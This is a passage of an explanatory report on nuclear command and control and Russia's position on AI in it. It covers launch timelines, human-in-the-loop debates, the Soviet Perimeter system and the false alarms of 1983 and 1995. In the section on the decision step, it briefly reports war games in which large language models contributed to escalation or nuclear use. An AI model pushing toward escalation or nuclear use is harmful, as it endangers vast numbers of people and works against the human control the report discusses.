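# Russia's position on artificial intelligence in nuclear command and on international limits to autonomous weapons

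## How a nuclear launch is ordered, and who makes rules for weapons

Russia and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear weapons. Russia takes part in two separate debates about artificial intelligence in war. One is about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications that detect an attack, decide on a response and send the launch order. The other is about autonomous weapons, which have no agreed legal definition but are described here as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Russian officials say that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a launch order after an attack has killed the country's leaders. Its diplomats vote against United Nations texts on AI in nuclear command and oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. Knowing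 how a launch is ordered and how states make rules for weapons helps in judging how these positions fit together. Much of the public detail on launch procedure is American, so the United States is the usual example.

### Four steps from sensor to missile

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American nuclear command system comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement that all of them have to meet. A president's launch order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. These aims conflict because a safeguard that stops a false order can also delay a real one.

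Under attack, the system has four jobs: warning, assessment, decision and transmission of the order. Software already helps with all of them, and nearly all of it follows fixed "if this, then that" rules written by programmers, so the same input always gives the same output. Machine-learning programs instead find patterns in a large body of examples and give probabilistic answers. Hruby and Miller (2021) explain in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that both kinds of program can fail abruptly. This happens when a fixed-rule program meets a condition for which nobody wrote a rule, or when a machine-learning program meets a situation unlike its training examples. The builders of a machine-learning program may also be unable to work out why it gave a particular answer. Partly for that reason, nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose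 reasoning they can follow and check, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

Infrared satellites first detect the hot plume of a rising missile, and ground radars then detect the missile in mid-flight. Fixed-rule software compares the signals with preset thresholds, such as a large thermal signature or a ballistic path, and generates an alert when a signal crosses one. In the American system, two independent kinds of sensor must agree first (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

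*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. The instruction lists the aurora and solar glare among the things a sensor can mistake for a launch, and it acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them. Commanders accept more false alarms in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a war zone, but they want almost none when the warning is of an attack on North America.

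Machine learning could search data from many more sensors, tell warheads from decoys, and track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and so can't be followed with simple trajectory calculations. Engineers would have to invent much of the training data, though, because there are records of missile tests but none of a massive nuclear attack. An enemy could also corrupt that data, or feed the finished program signals designed to mislead it.

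Assessment means working out whether the alert is real, how big the attack is and where it is heading. Existing software calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, impact point and time to impact, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases. Human crews then judge how much confidence to place in the result. Newer tools merge more sources. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. A single picture is quicker to read, but the two-sensor rule protects against error only because infrared and radar tend to go wrong in different ways. A program that blends their data before anyone looks at either source could leave crews without two independent checks.

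In the United States, only the president can order nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this to a National Security Council policy of 1948. Software lays out prepared options and their likely consequences. Hruby and Miller imagine a machine-learning system that would also estimate how an enemy would respond, by playing a conflict against itself many times. But there have been few nuclear crises for such a system to learn from. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies and war games in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots, contributed to escalation or nuclear use.

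Once the president has decided, pre-programmed software composes an authenticated message and sends it over several routes at once, in case an attack has cut some of them. Machine learning seems least alarming at this stage, where it could monitor the network for intruders and route messages around damaged links. Hruby and Miller rate the risk as relatively low, although any added program gives an intruder something new to attack.

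### First strike, launch on warning and retaliatory strike

A first strike opens a nuclear war, typically with the aim of destroying the other side's weapons before it can use them. Launch on warning means launching after an attack is detected but before its warheads land; Russian writers call this a retaliatory-meeting strike. A retaliatory strike means launching after enemy warheads have landed. American officials call their own launch-on-warning option "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues consider misleading because the American missiles would leave before anything had exploded.

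Launch on warning saves missiles in fixed silos from destruction on the ground, but a leader must act on sensor readings alone. A retaliatory strike removes most of the doubt about whether an attack is real, but it works only if enough weapons, and somebody with the authority to fire them, survive. Planners may therefore be tempted to use automation to help people act faster under launch on warning, and to automate retaliation in case the people who would order it are dead, which is the situation Perimeter was designed for.

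### How many minutes a leader has

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timeline for an American launch on warning of Russian land-based missiles. A satellite detects the plume one minute after launch. By minute four, the warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If their confidence is medium or high, staff spend the next five minutes reaching the president and whichever advisers they can find. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute, until minute ten, to explain the threat and the options.

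The first warheads explode on American soil between minutes 27 and 30. Before then, the president must prove their identity with a code, the Pentagon must send a short launch order, crews must authenticate it, and the missiles need five minutes to leave their silos. These steps take roughly ten minutes, so the president must decide whether to launch by minute 17.

A missile launched from a submarine arrives sooner, and the closer the submarine is, the shorter the flight. The right-hand column uses an assumed flight time of 15 minutes and keeps Blair's other figures.

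| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile (assumed flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 27 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detection, first confirmation and briefing | minus 10 | minus 10 |
| Authentication, transmission and launch | minus 10 | minus 10 |
| Left for the decision | 7 minutes | none (5 minutes short) |

Whether a president could launch silo-based missiles before a nearby submarine's missiles hit them depends on how long a launch takes, and estimates differ. A declassified 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from a president's decision to missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes, so even an immediate decision would come two minutes too late. NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, estimates that launching land-based missiles takes only two minutes, which would leave three minutes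 to decide. On either estimate, the president would have almost no time to think. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could leave even less time, since Blair expects that stealthy ones would probably reach their targets undetected.

Even in the land-based case, seven minutes is a generous estimate, because in Blair's timeline the ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. A president who waited for confirmation to finish would have two minutes left. This may be why published estimates vary so much, as they do not all seem to measure the same interval. NTI allows two to three minutes at best, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than ten, and Hruby and Miller write of about 15.

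American missiles need less than thirty minutes to reach Russia, so a Russian leader who wanted to launch on warning would face a similar deadline. The deadline applies only to weapons that an attack would destroy. In Blair's timeline, American submarines, which are hidden at sea, start firing at minute 35 or later, after the first warheads have landed.

If software shortened detection and assessment by three minutes, the leader could have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. That is the best argument for machine learning in early warning, but it holds only if the faster assessment is as reliable as the slower one and the leader gets the saved time.

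### Automated, automatic, and the human in the loop

An automated system processes and transmits information but waits for a person to act, while an automatic system acts by itself. The American warning procedure that Hayes describes is automated. Software prepares a missile report, and in peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send it. In a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one action. Without the button, the system would be automatic, even with the same sensors and software.

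Analysts describe a person's role in an automated system in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine stops until a person makes the final decision. A human on the loop supervises while the machine runs and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine runs by itself. A single command system can combine these arrangements. Hruby and Miller report that in February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued before Congress for a human on the loop in detecting nuclear missiles, because waiting for a person at that step loses the machine's speed advantage. The launch decision could still have a human in the loop. Current American policy, as written, is stricter. The United States promises to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which seems to cover warning and assessment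 too.

Requiring a human to approve a launch may not prevent a mistaken one. A leader might see a display reporting an attack with high confidence, hear a recommended response and have seven minutes to accept or reject it. The leader cannot inspect the satellite data, and has no time to ask a second team to repeat the analysis by other means. If the program has mistaken something harmless for a missile, the leader will probably approve the recommended response. People often distrust a machine's advice at first, but some research suggests that they later accept it even against their own expert judgement, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Su and colleagues worry that operators may come to take a program's suggestions for their own conclusions. According to NTI's description of the American procedure, nobody can countermand a launch order if the alarm turns out to be false.

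A person is still useful, because they can refuse, and can notice that an attack makes no political sense when no crisis is under way. Hruby and Miller report that analysts regard people and machines together as more reliable than machines alone. But to disagree with a machine, a person needs independent information, time, and some understanding of how the machine fails. Human control, in the fuller sense, is a person's ability to understand and stop a machine's use of force as well as approve it.

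States disagree on how much human involvement to require. In discussions of autonomous weapons, the United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain says that human involvement will vary with the context, and Russia objects to defining degrees of involvement at all.

### Two kinds of forum

Diplomats take these questions to two main places. One is the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopts resolutions by majority and sends them to the full Assembly. The resolutions show how many governments hold a view, and they can ask for reports or set up meetings, but they do not legally bind any state.

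The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. They can add protocols that bind the states that accept them, and have done so for weapons such as blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014, and its Group of Governmental Experts now handles the work. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, including Russia, which can be outvoted in the General Assembly. Supporters of consensus argue that a treaty without the major military powers would restrain few of the weapons that matter.

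The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so nuclear command falls outside its ordinary work. A rule on autonomous weapons agreed there would not automatically settle what a computer may do in a nuclear warning centre. Governments have raised that subject in the General Assembly, at review meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in direct talks. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. According to Su and colleagues, some officials from states without nuclear weapons have objected in private that a promise of human control could seem to legitimise a nuclear strike so long as a human orders it.

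## 1967 to 1991: the Soviet Union automates the launch order

In the 1960s, Soviet crews needed five to six hours to fuel a long-range missile and attach its warhead. With missiles this slow to prepare, the Soviet Union couldn't absorb an attack and then retaliate, so its planners expected to fire first if an American attack seemed to be coming. General Andrian Danilevich, who served in the Soviet General Staff from 1964 to 1990, explained this to an American interviewer in 1992. His account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study written for the Pentagon, alongside those of other Soviet officers, officials and weapon designers. The study is one of the main sources on how the Soviet Union automated its launch orders, but its witnesses contradict each other on whether a machine could start a nuclear strike without a person.

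### Why the order had to travel faster

By about 1970, the Soviet Union had missiles that stored their fuel on board and could be ready in a minute or two. Many stood in protective underground silos spread over a huge country, and the order to fire had to reach every site. The Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch that operates land-based intercontinental missiles, had started out in 1959 with a simple command system taken over from the artillery, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). A slow order could waste most of the time that the new missiles had saved.

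Warning times were also short. Danilevich recalled that the early-warning radar near Riga gave five or ten minutes' notice. Satellites later raised this to about 30 minutes for missiles launched from the United States. But in 1983 NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could hit the western Soviet Union within ten minutes. Vitalii Kataev, a defence official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings couldn't reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. The Pershing's published range fell short of Moscow, so he may have been wrong about that, but Soviet officials clearly feared a "decapitating" strike, one that would kill the people who could order retaliation.

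General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who was responsible for their control systems, said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. His main objective was therefore a system that could launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that if the Soviet Union waited to retaliate until after a full-scale attack, it would manage to launch only two percent of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' research institute put the figure at ten percent. Fragile communications were part of the problem, since a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

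Besides speed and survival, the Soviet system needed protection against unauthorized launches. Danilevich said that the General Staff first worked on locks to provide this, and then turned to "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch. American planners call the conflict between these goals "always/never".

### Signal, Kazbek and the briefcase

In 1967, Soviet designers began work on Signal, a command link that could carry 30 prepared orders from headquarters to the missile units. An upgraded version, Signal-M, came into use in the mid-1970s. It stored several prepared attack plans and had a remote-control launch button, according to American journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of these systems and the arms race. By Korobushin's account, an order eventually took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site in the country.

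His other figures are enough to reconstruct the Soviet timetable for launch on warning. Commanders treated an attack as confirmed only once radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, four minutes remained. The order took 13 seconds and preparing the missiles took 60, which left a little under three minutes to launch them from their silos. This could work against missiles from the United States, provided that the leaders were alive and reachable. A Pershing II would have landed before the leaders' ten minutes were over.

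Kazbek, the network that connects the leaders to the nuclear forces, links all the people and agencies involved in commanding them, according to Tsypkin's *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (2004). A second network, Kavkaz, plugs into Kazbek and lets senior officials talk to each other while they decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Cheget is a portable terminal for Kavkaz, built into a briefcase that goes everywhere with the leader. It was developed in the early 1980s and entered service around the time Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff hold the other two briefcases.

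Before all this there was "no special procedure to speak of", Danilevich said. He remembered that flocks of geese had set off false warnings, and that planners responded by involving several people in the decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by the researcher Pavel Podvig, sets out the procedure that resulted:

1. The early-warning centre alerts the General Staff, and a satellite warning of a surprise attack activates Kazbek.
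2. The supreme commander (the country's leader) can issue a "preliminary command". This connects the links in the system so that a launch order could pass through them, but launches nothing.
3. Radar confirms the attack, and the warning system transmits a formal "missile attack" signal. Without this signal, the leader can't send a launch order at all.
4. The leader decides, on the advice of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and sends the order to the General Staff's command post.
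5. The command post sends out the launch order with a code that proves it is genuine, the chosen plan of attack, and the codes that release the weapons.

So the briefcase carries a leader's permission, and the General Staff does the rest. The third step also makes it harder for a leader to start a war alone. In a Soviet first strike, no incoming missiles would trigger the signal, so officers would have to generate it by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister. Ryabikhin describes a different safeguard, in which the command posts need codes from at least two of the three briefcases. Either arrangement is stricter than the American president's sole authority. But the evidence is thin. Almost no information about the system is public, according to the chapter in Podvig's book, which relies heavily on a 1995 book by Bruce Blair, the American specialist on launch procedures,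 and on articles by Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

All these safeguards depended on the warning being right. In 1983 the Soviet Oko early-warning satellites were new, and the country's leaders were unusually nervous. According to the History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, a speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, shows that from 1981 the agency's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

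Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the computers at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command bunker near Moscow, indicated that an American missile was on its way, and later that four more were. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide whether to pass this on as a real attack. He judged it a false alarm, although he had no direct way to check.

Petrov later gave his reasons. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made no sense as an opening move. He didn't fully trust the new satellites. Ground radar had found nothing after several minutes, but this was weak evidence because radar can't detect missiles below the horizon. No missiles arrived, and investigators found that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that lined up with the satellites' orbits. The software had misidentified the glare as missile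 plumes. Engineers later corrected the fault by checking the readings against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log.

Blair thought this was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. If the procedure in Podvig's book already applied in 1983, a satellite warning could have alerted the leaders but couldn't have unlocked the launch order until radar confirmed the attack, and radar would have found nothing. That makes the common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war harder to support. Still, while waiting for radar, the leaders would have believed that an attack might be under way, in a year when they half expected one.

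Petrov's reasoning drew on things that no sensor had measured, such as what a sensible attacker would do. Ryabikhin reports that Oko's designers chose to rely less on human judgment. The original plan included both an automatic channel and a visual one, through which an operator would evaluate the satellite picture. The designers later removed the visual channel, arguing that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion. In the system as Ryabikhin describes it, software raises the threat level by itself, and an operator can only argue through a separate channel that a warning is mistaken. He doesn't date the change, so it may have had nothing to do with Petrov.

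### How Perimeter was meant to work

Kazbek could deliver an order quickly, but somebody had to be alive to give it. Perimeter was the answer to this problem. Work on it began in 1974. Yarynich, who helped build it, described how it operated to the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009):

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. The rest of the time it lies nearly dormant.
2. A network of sensors measures ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
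3. If the readings point to a nuclear explosion, the equipment checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour goes by without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because somebody is presumably still alive to give orders.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes directly to the duty crew in a protected bunker.
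5. The crew can then fire the command rockets.

The conditions differ slightly in Podvig's book, where the equipment must have lost contact with the supreme commander, sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions, and the supreme commander must have authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably early in the crisis. A central or reserve command post could then launch with its own codes. Accounts of the crew also vary. Hoffman describes three officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes one man with a launch button.

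A command rocket carries a radio transmitter where the warhead would normally be. The Yuzhnoye design bureau in Soviet Ukraine built the first version from an existing intercontinental missile, the MR UR-100, with a transmitter package of about 1.4 tonnes. According to Korobushin, the rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary missile silos were built for. In flight, a rocket would broadcast the launch order and the release codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without their crews, who might be dead. Submarines and bombers would probably receive the order directly or through relay stations. The United States had a similar system, with a transmitter on a Minuteman missile, and Danilevich said the Americans had it first.

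The command rocket made seven test flights from 1979 to 1986, of which six succeeded fully and one partly. Published accounts describe a test in November 1984 of the whole final stage, in which a command rocket broadcast the launch order and an intercontinental missile took off in response. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

Other sources give different dates. KPBS (2009), an American public broadcaster, dated the system to 1984, and Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, gives 1986. Kataev claimed that the command rockets were operational by the mid- to late 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with test flights that began in 1979. Korobushin also mentioned a system from 1977 that could order missile launches. The witnesses may have been dating different parts of the system, or an earlier one.

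### Was a person always required?

Five Soviet insiders have described what would set off the command rockets. The first four spoke to Hines and colleagues.

| Witness | Year | Could the rockets launch without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, Strategic Rocket Forces | 1992 | Yes, once somebody had switched the system on in a crisis |
| Danilevich, General Staff | 1992 | No; the military considered the idea and rejected it |
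| Kataev, Central Committee | 1993 | Yes, once a leader had unblocked it |
| Viktor Surikov, missile institute | 1993 | No; his team designed the trigger, but the military turned it down |
| Yarynich, Strategic Rocket Forces | 2009 | No; a duty crew made the final decision |

Korobushin said that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the rockets, and that nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set off the system, he replied that it was not on and that commanders would activate it only during a crisis.

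Surikov's testimony contradicts Korobushin's. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger, and that both his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. If Hines and colleagues recorded this correctly, Korobushin had told an American about a working system that he had helped to cancel. Korobushin mentioned the system when asked about a 1980 American directive that press reports had linked to plans for attacking the Soviet leadership, and he said such plans would have been futile. He may have been describing a design as if it were a deployed system, or he may have wanted the Pentagon to believe the system existed.

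The records also differ in quality. The interviewers taped the interview in which Danilevich denied that the automatic trigger existed, but wrote up Korobushin's and Surikov's from notes. Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview and gave his own account of the trigger six months later, so the two witnesses who say that it worked are not independent. But Korobushin had run the Rocket Forces' control systems and was well placed to know. Danilevich was not entirely consistent, since earlier in the same interview he had described a rocket that launched after seismic readings showed a massive strike.

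Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "automatic", because a machine could replace a person at two points in the launch chain. At the end of the chain, a silo missile receives the radio signal and launches without any action by its crew. By most accounts this step was automatic. The dispute is about the start of the chain, where a person or a machine has to fire the command rockets. A witness who said that Perimeter launched missiles automatically could have meant either step.

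The Soviet Union also seems to have designed two fully automatic versions. Surikov's used sensors, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another that used a timer. The supreme commander would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. This would let the leader call off retaliation after a false alarm, but the rockets would also launch if a broken cable kept the order from arriving. According to the chapter, planners worried that they might be unable to stop the process once it had started, and by all indications they never deployed this version. Danilevich rejected automatic triggers in general for much the same reason, as he thought they could cause an accidental nuclear war.

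Western writers are similarly divided. Blair made the system public in the West in a *New York Times* article in October 1993. He described bunkers that officials would switch on in a crisis, and equipment that would signal the command rockets if sensors detected an attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders broke. Yarynich wrote a piece for the same newspaper, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". But Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) cites a 2003 article by Blair and a 2002 book by the historian Steven Zaloga for the view that the automatic trigger did become operational. Hoffman sides with Yarynich. He says the Soviets planned a machine that needed no human action, decided that it was crazy, and put the three duty officers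 in its place.

More recently, Ryabikhin has repeated "unconfirmed information" that artificial intelligence software forms the core of Perimeter. Nothing in the insiders' testimony supports this for the Soviet period, since the conditions they list are fixed rules. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise describes a rules-based system that hands launch authority to a lower-level official.

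The Perimeter of 1985 probably needed a person twice, once to switch it on and once to fire the command rockets. Most of the testimony supports this, including that of the man whose team designed the alternative. But the witnesses spoke years later and had reputations to protect, and Western accounts often draw on the same few of them. No one has published a design document or operating order that would settle the matter.

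Even if the crew did have the last word, they may not have been much of a safeguard. Thompson points out that the officer in the bunker would be a soldier, cut off from everyone, with a checklist to follow and every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Asked what he would do in that position, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The crew would at least be reacting to explosions and not to a warning that might be false. But with no one to ask, they would probably not know who had attacked or whether the war could still be stopped.

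### Did Perimeter make a hasty launch less likely?

Yarynich was proud of the system because it took pressure off senior leaders. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he says in Thompson's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

According to this argument, Perimeter eased the pressure on a Soviet leader to launch after an alarm like the one in September 1983. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, but if the leader waited and the alarm was real, the leadership might be dead within minutes and nobody would retaliate. Fear of that outcome would push the leader to launch. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait, since the duty crew could still retaliate if explosions followed, and nothing would happen if they didn't. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian whom Thompson quotes, said that the purpose was "to cool down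 all these hotheads and extremists". The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the Soviets built Perimeter partly to deter themselves.

The logic seems sound, but it depends partly on the leader believing that enough missiles would survive to make waiting tolerable. Danilevich thought that a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. The Rocket Forces' institute estimated that about that much would survive, but Kalashnikov's figure was only a fifth as large. A leader who had seen Kalashnikov's figure might well have preferred to launch early. The military didn't plan around waiting, either. Korobushin said that all its calculations assumed launch on warning, and that nobody would otherwise have spent billions of roubles on such a fast command system. Perimeter gave the leader the option of waiting, but he could still launch on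 warning. There is no public evidence that a Soviet leader ever relied on Perimeter to hold back.

Danilevich objected instead that other weapons could do the same job more safely. Mobile missiles and submarines are hard to destroy, so a country with enough of them can wait without handing launch authority to a bunker. He also thought that better early warning and faster missiles had left enough time to gather a group of decision makers. This second point is less convincing because a Pershing II would have allowed so little time.

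Switching Perimeter on also carries a risk. Until somebody switches it off, a few officers will gain the authority to launch everything if a communications link breaks and a nuclear weapon explodes. In a war in Europe, conventional bombing could have broken the link, and a single nuclear strike on Soviet territory could have met the second condition. Perimeter might then have turned a limited nuclear exchange into a total one while the leaders were still alive.

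The best-known objection to Perimeter is that it was secret. A system that guarantees retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union told nobody. An interview reproduced by Daily Kos (2009) calls this "a dangerous mistake". American strategists were openly discussing strikes on the Soviet leadership in the early 1980s, and knowing about Perimeter might have persuaded them that such strikes were pointless. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described the system to former CIA director James Woolsey years after the Cold War, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

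Thompson gives several reasons why the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. It was secretive about everything, and it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew of it. And if the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, only they had to know. But that doesn't show that secrecy was wise, because Perimeter could have restrained the Americans too if they had known about it. The government did make other threats of retaliation openly. Danilevich said that it promised an all-out response to even a single American nuclear weapon, while the General Staff expected that the leaders would in fact meet and discuss what to do.

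### August 1991: the briefcase disappears

The Soviet command system lost contact with its supreme commander, Mikhail Gorbachev, once, because of a coup at home rather than an American attack. On 18 August 1991, a group of senior officials who opposed Gorbachev's reforms placed him under house arrest at his holiday residence in Crimea. At 4:32 that afternoon, the officers who looked after his Cheget lost all communications except a radio telephone to the local exchange. When they asked the exchange why, they were told there had been "a breakdown". The next morning, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded their unit from Moscow, heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable, but he had already learned of the coup from the radio and doubted the explanation.

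On 19 August the General Staff ordered the officers back to Moscow with the briefcase, whose memory they had erased. Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow then deactivated the other two briefcases, which belonged to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, both supporters of the coup. The commanders of the Rocket Forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to block any nuclear orders from the plotters. Tsypkin concludes that the technical barriers worked and that the weakness was political. The KGB ran the president's telephone lines and could cut them, and the officers responsible for the briefcase accepted this.

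Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union could have retaliated during those days. Boldyrev testified that without the president's terminal the whole nuclear command system was disabled. Yuri Maslyukov, who had headed the commission that oversaw the arms industry, said that the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. Both may have been right, if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and Maslyukov meant a backup one.

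The coup also shows why Perimeter's designers wanted more than one condition. In the version described in Podvig's book, the first condition is that the equipment has lost contact with the supreme commander. A few plotters with access to a telephone exchange cut off that contact in peacetime. There were no nuclear explosions, and nothing suggests that Gorbachev had authorised a strike in advance. Under the rejected timer design, the same cut cable could have led to a launch if a leader had already activated the system.

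## 1991 to 2020: what Russia kept and rebuilt

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four months after the coup, Russia kept the nuclear briefcases and the launch procedures but lost part of its warning network. Soviet engineers had built the radars around the edges of the country, so several were now in other states. The radar near Riga that had given Danilevich his five or ten minutes' notice was in independent Latvia, and others were in Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

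Russia kept using some of these radars by agreement, then gave most of them up. In July 2007 it began to end its arrangement to receive data from the Mukachevo and Sevastopol radars in Ukraine, according to Russian strategic nuclear forces (2007), a website that Podvig runs. According to the site's *Blog archive*, Russia suspended the Gabala radar in Azerbaijan in December 2012, and the Balkhash radar in Kazakhstan had stopped operating by August 2020. Russia still uses the radar at Baranovichi in Belarus.

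Replacing the satellites took longer. Russia couldn't afford to start building new ones in the 1990s, so it relied largely on hardware left over from the Soviet era, as Hendrickx explains in *EKS*, an article on their successor system.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and it looked like a Trident, the missile American submarines carry, to the operators of the warning radar at Olenegorsk in the Russian Arctic. The Nuclear Museum quotes Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the warning system, who remembered a duty officer reporting a ballistic missile from Norwegian territory.

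Petrov had reasoned in 1983 that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. But Russian officers had reason to worry about even one, because a warhead that exploded at high altitude could blind their radars just before a larger attack.

Norway had told Russia about the launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry sent neighbouring countries a letter with the launch site, the expected impact areas and a window of dates from 15 January to 10 February. Chatham House, a London institute, found two accounts of what happened next. In one, the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter on, and in the other, it was lost in the mail. The letter did not reach the radar operators, but the equipment seems to have worked. The radar had picked up a real rocket, and the two satellites that then covered the American missile fields were functioning correctly.

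Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said soon afterwards that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the later accounts. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American nuclear policy specialist, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers had probably told him he had to launch, but qualified this with "we believe". Podvig rated the danger "3 out of 10". He thinks the alarm probably got as far as the command centre of the early-warning army, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the suitcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

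Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. Within two days of it, Veronika Kutsilo suggested in *Kommersant* that Yeltsin was reminding the West of his arsenal while the war in Chechnya was embarrassing his army. Sources told *Izvestia* in 1997 that the warning troops had used the incident to prove their worth and delay a takeover by the Strategic Rocket Forces.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote the most useful account because it distinguishes how far the alert went from how dangerous it was. According to Sokov, the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, and the alert went automatically up to Yeltsin's briefcase. Officers then assessed the situation within minutes and stood down, and the alert reportedly never reached the launch teams. That last point is disputed, because Hoffman wrote in 1998 that alert levels rose throughout the strategic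 forces.

Podvig's low score rests partly on his view that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before retaliating. Korobushin had said that the military planned to launch on warning. Even if he was right, the incident looks fairly mild, because one rocket flying towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia, was unlikely to produce the formal attack signal that a launch order required.

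Sharing launch data was the obvious remedy. Ryabikhin recalls that Russia and the United States came close to opening a joint centre for this in Moscow but never did.

### New radars and a gap in orbit

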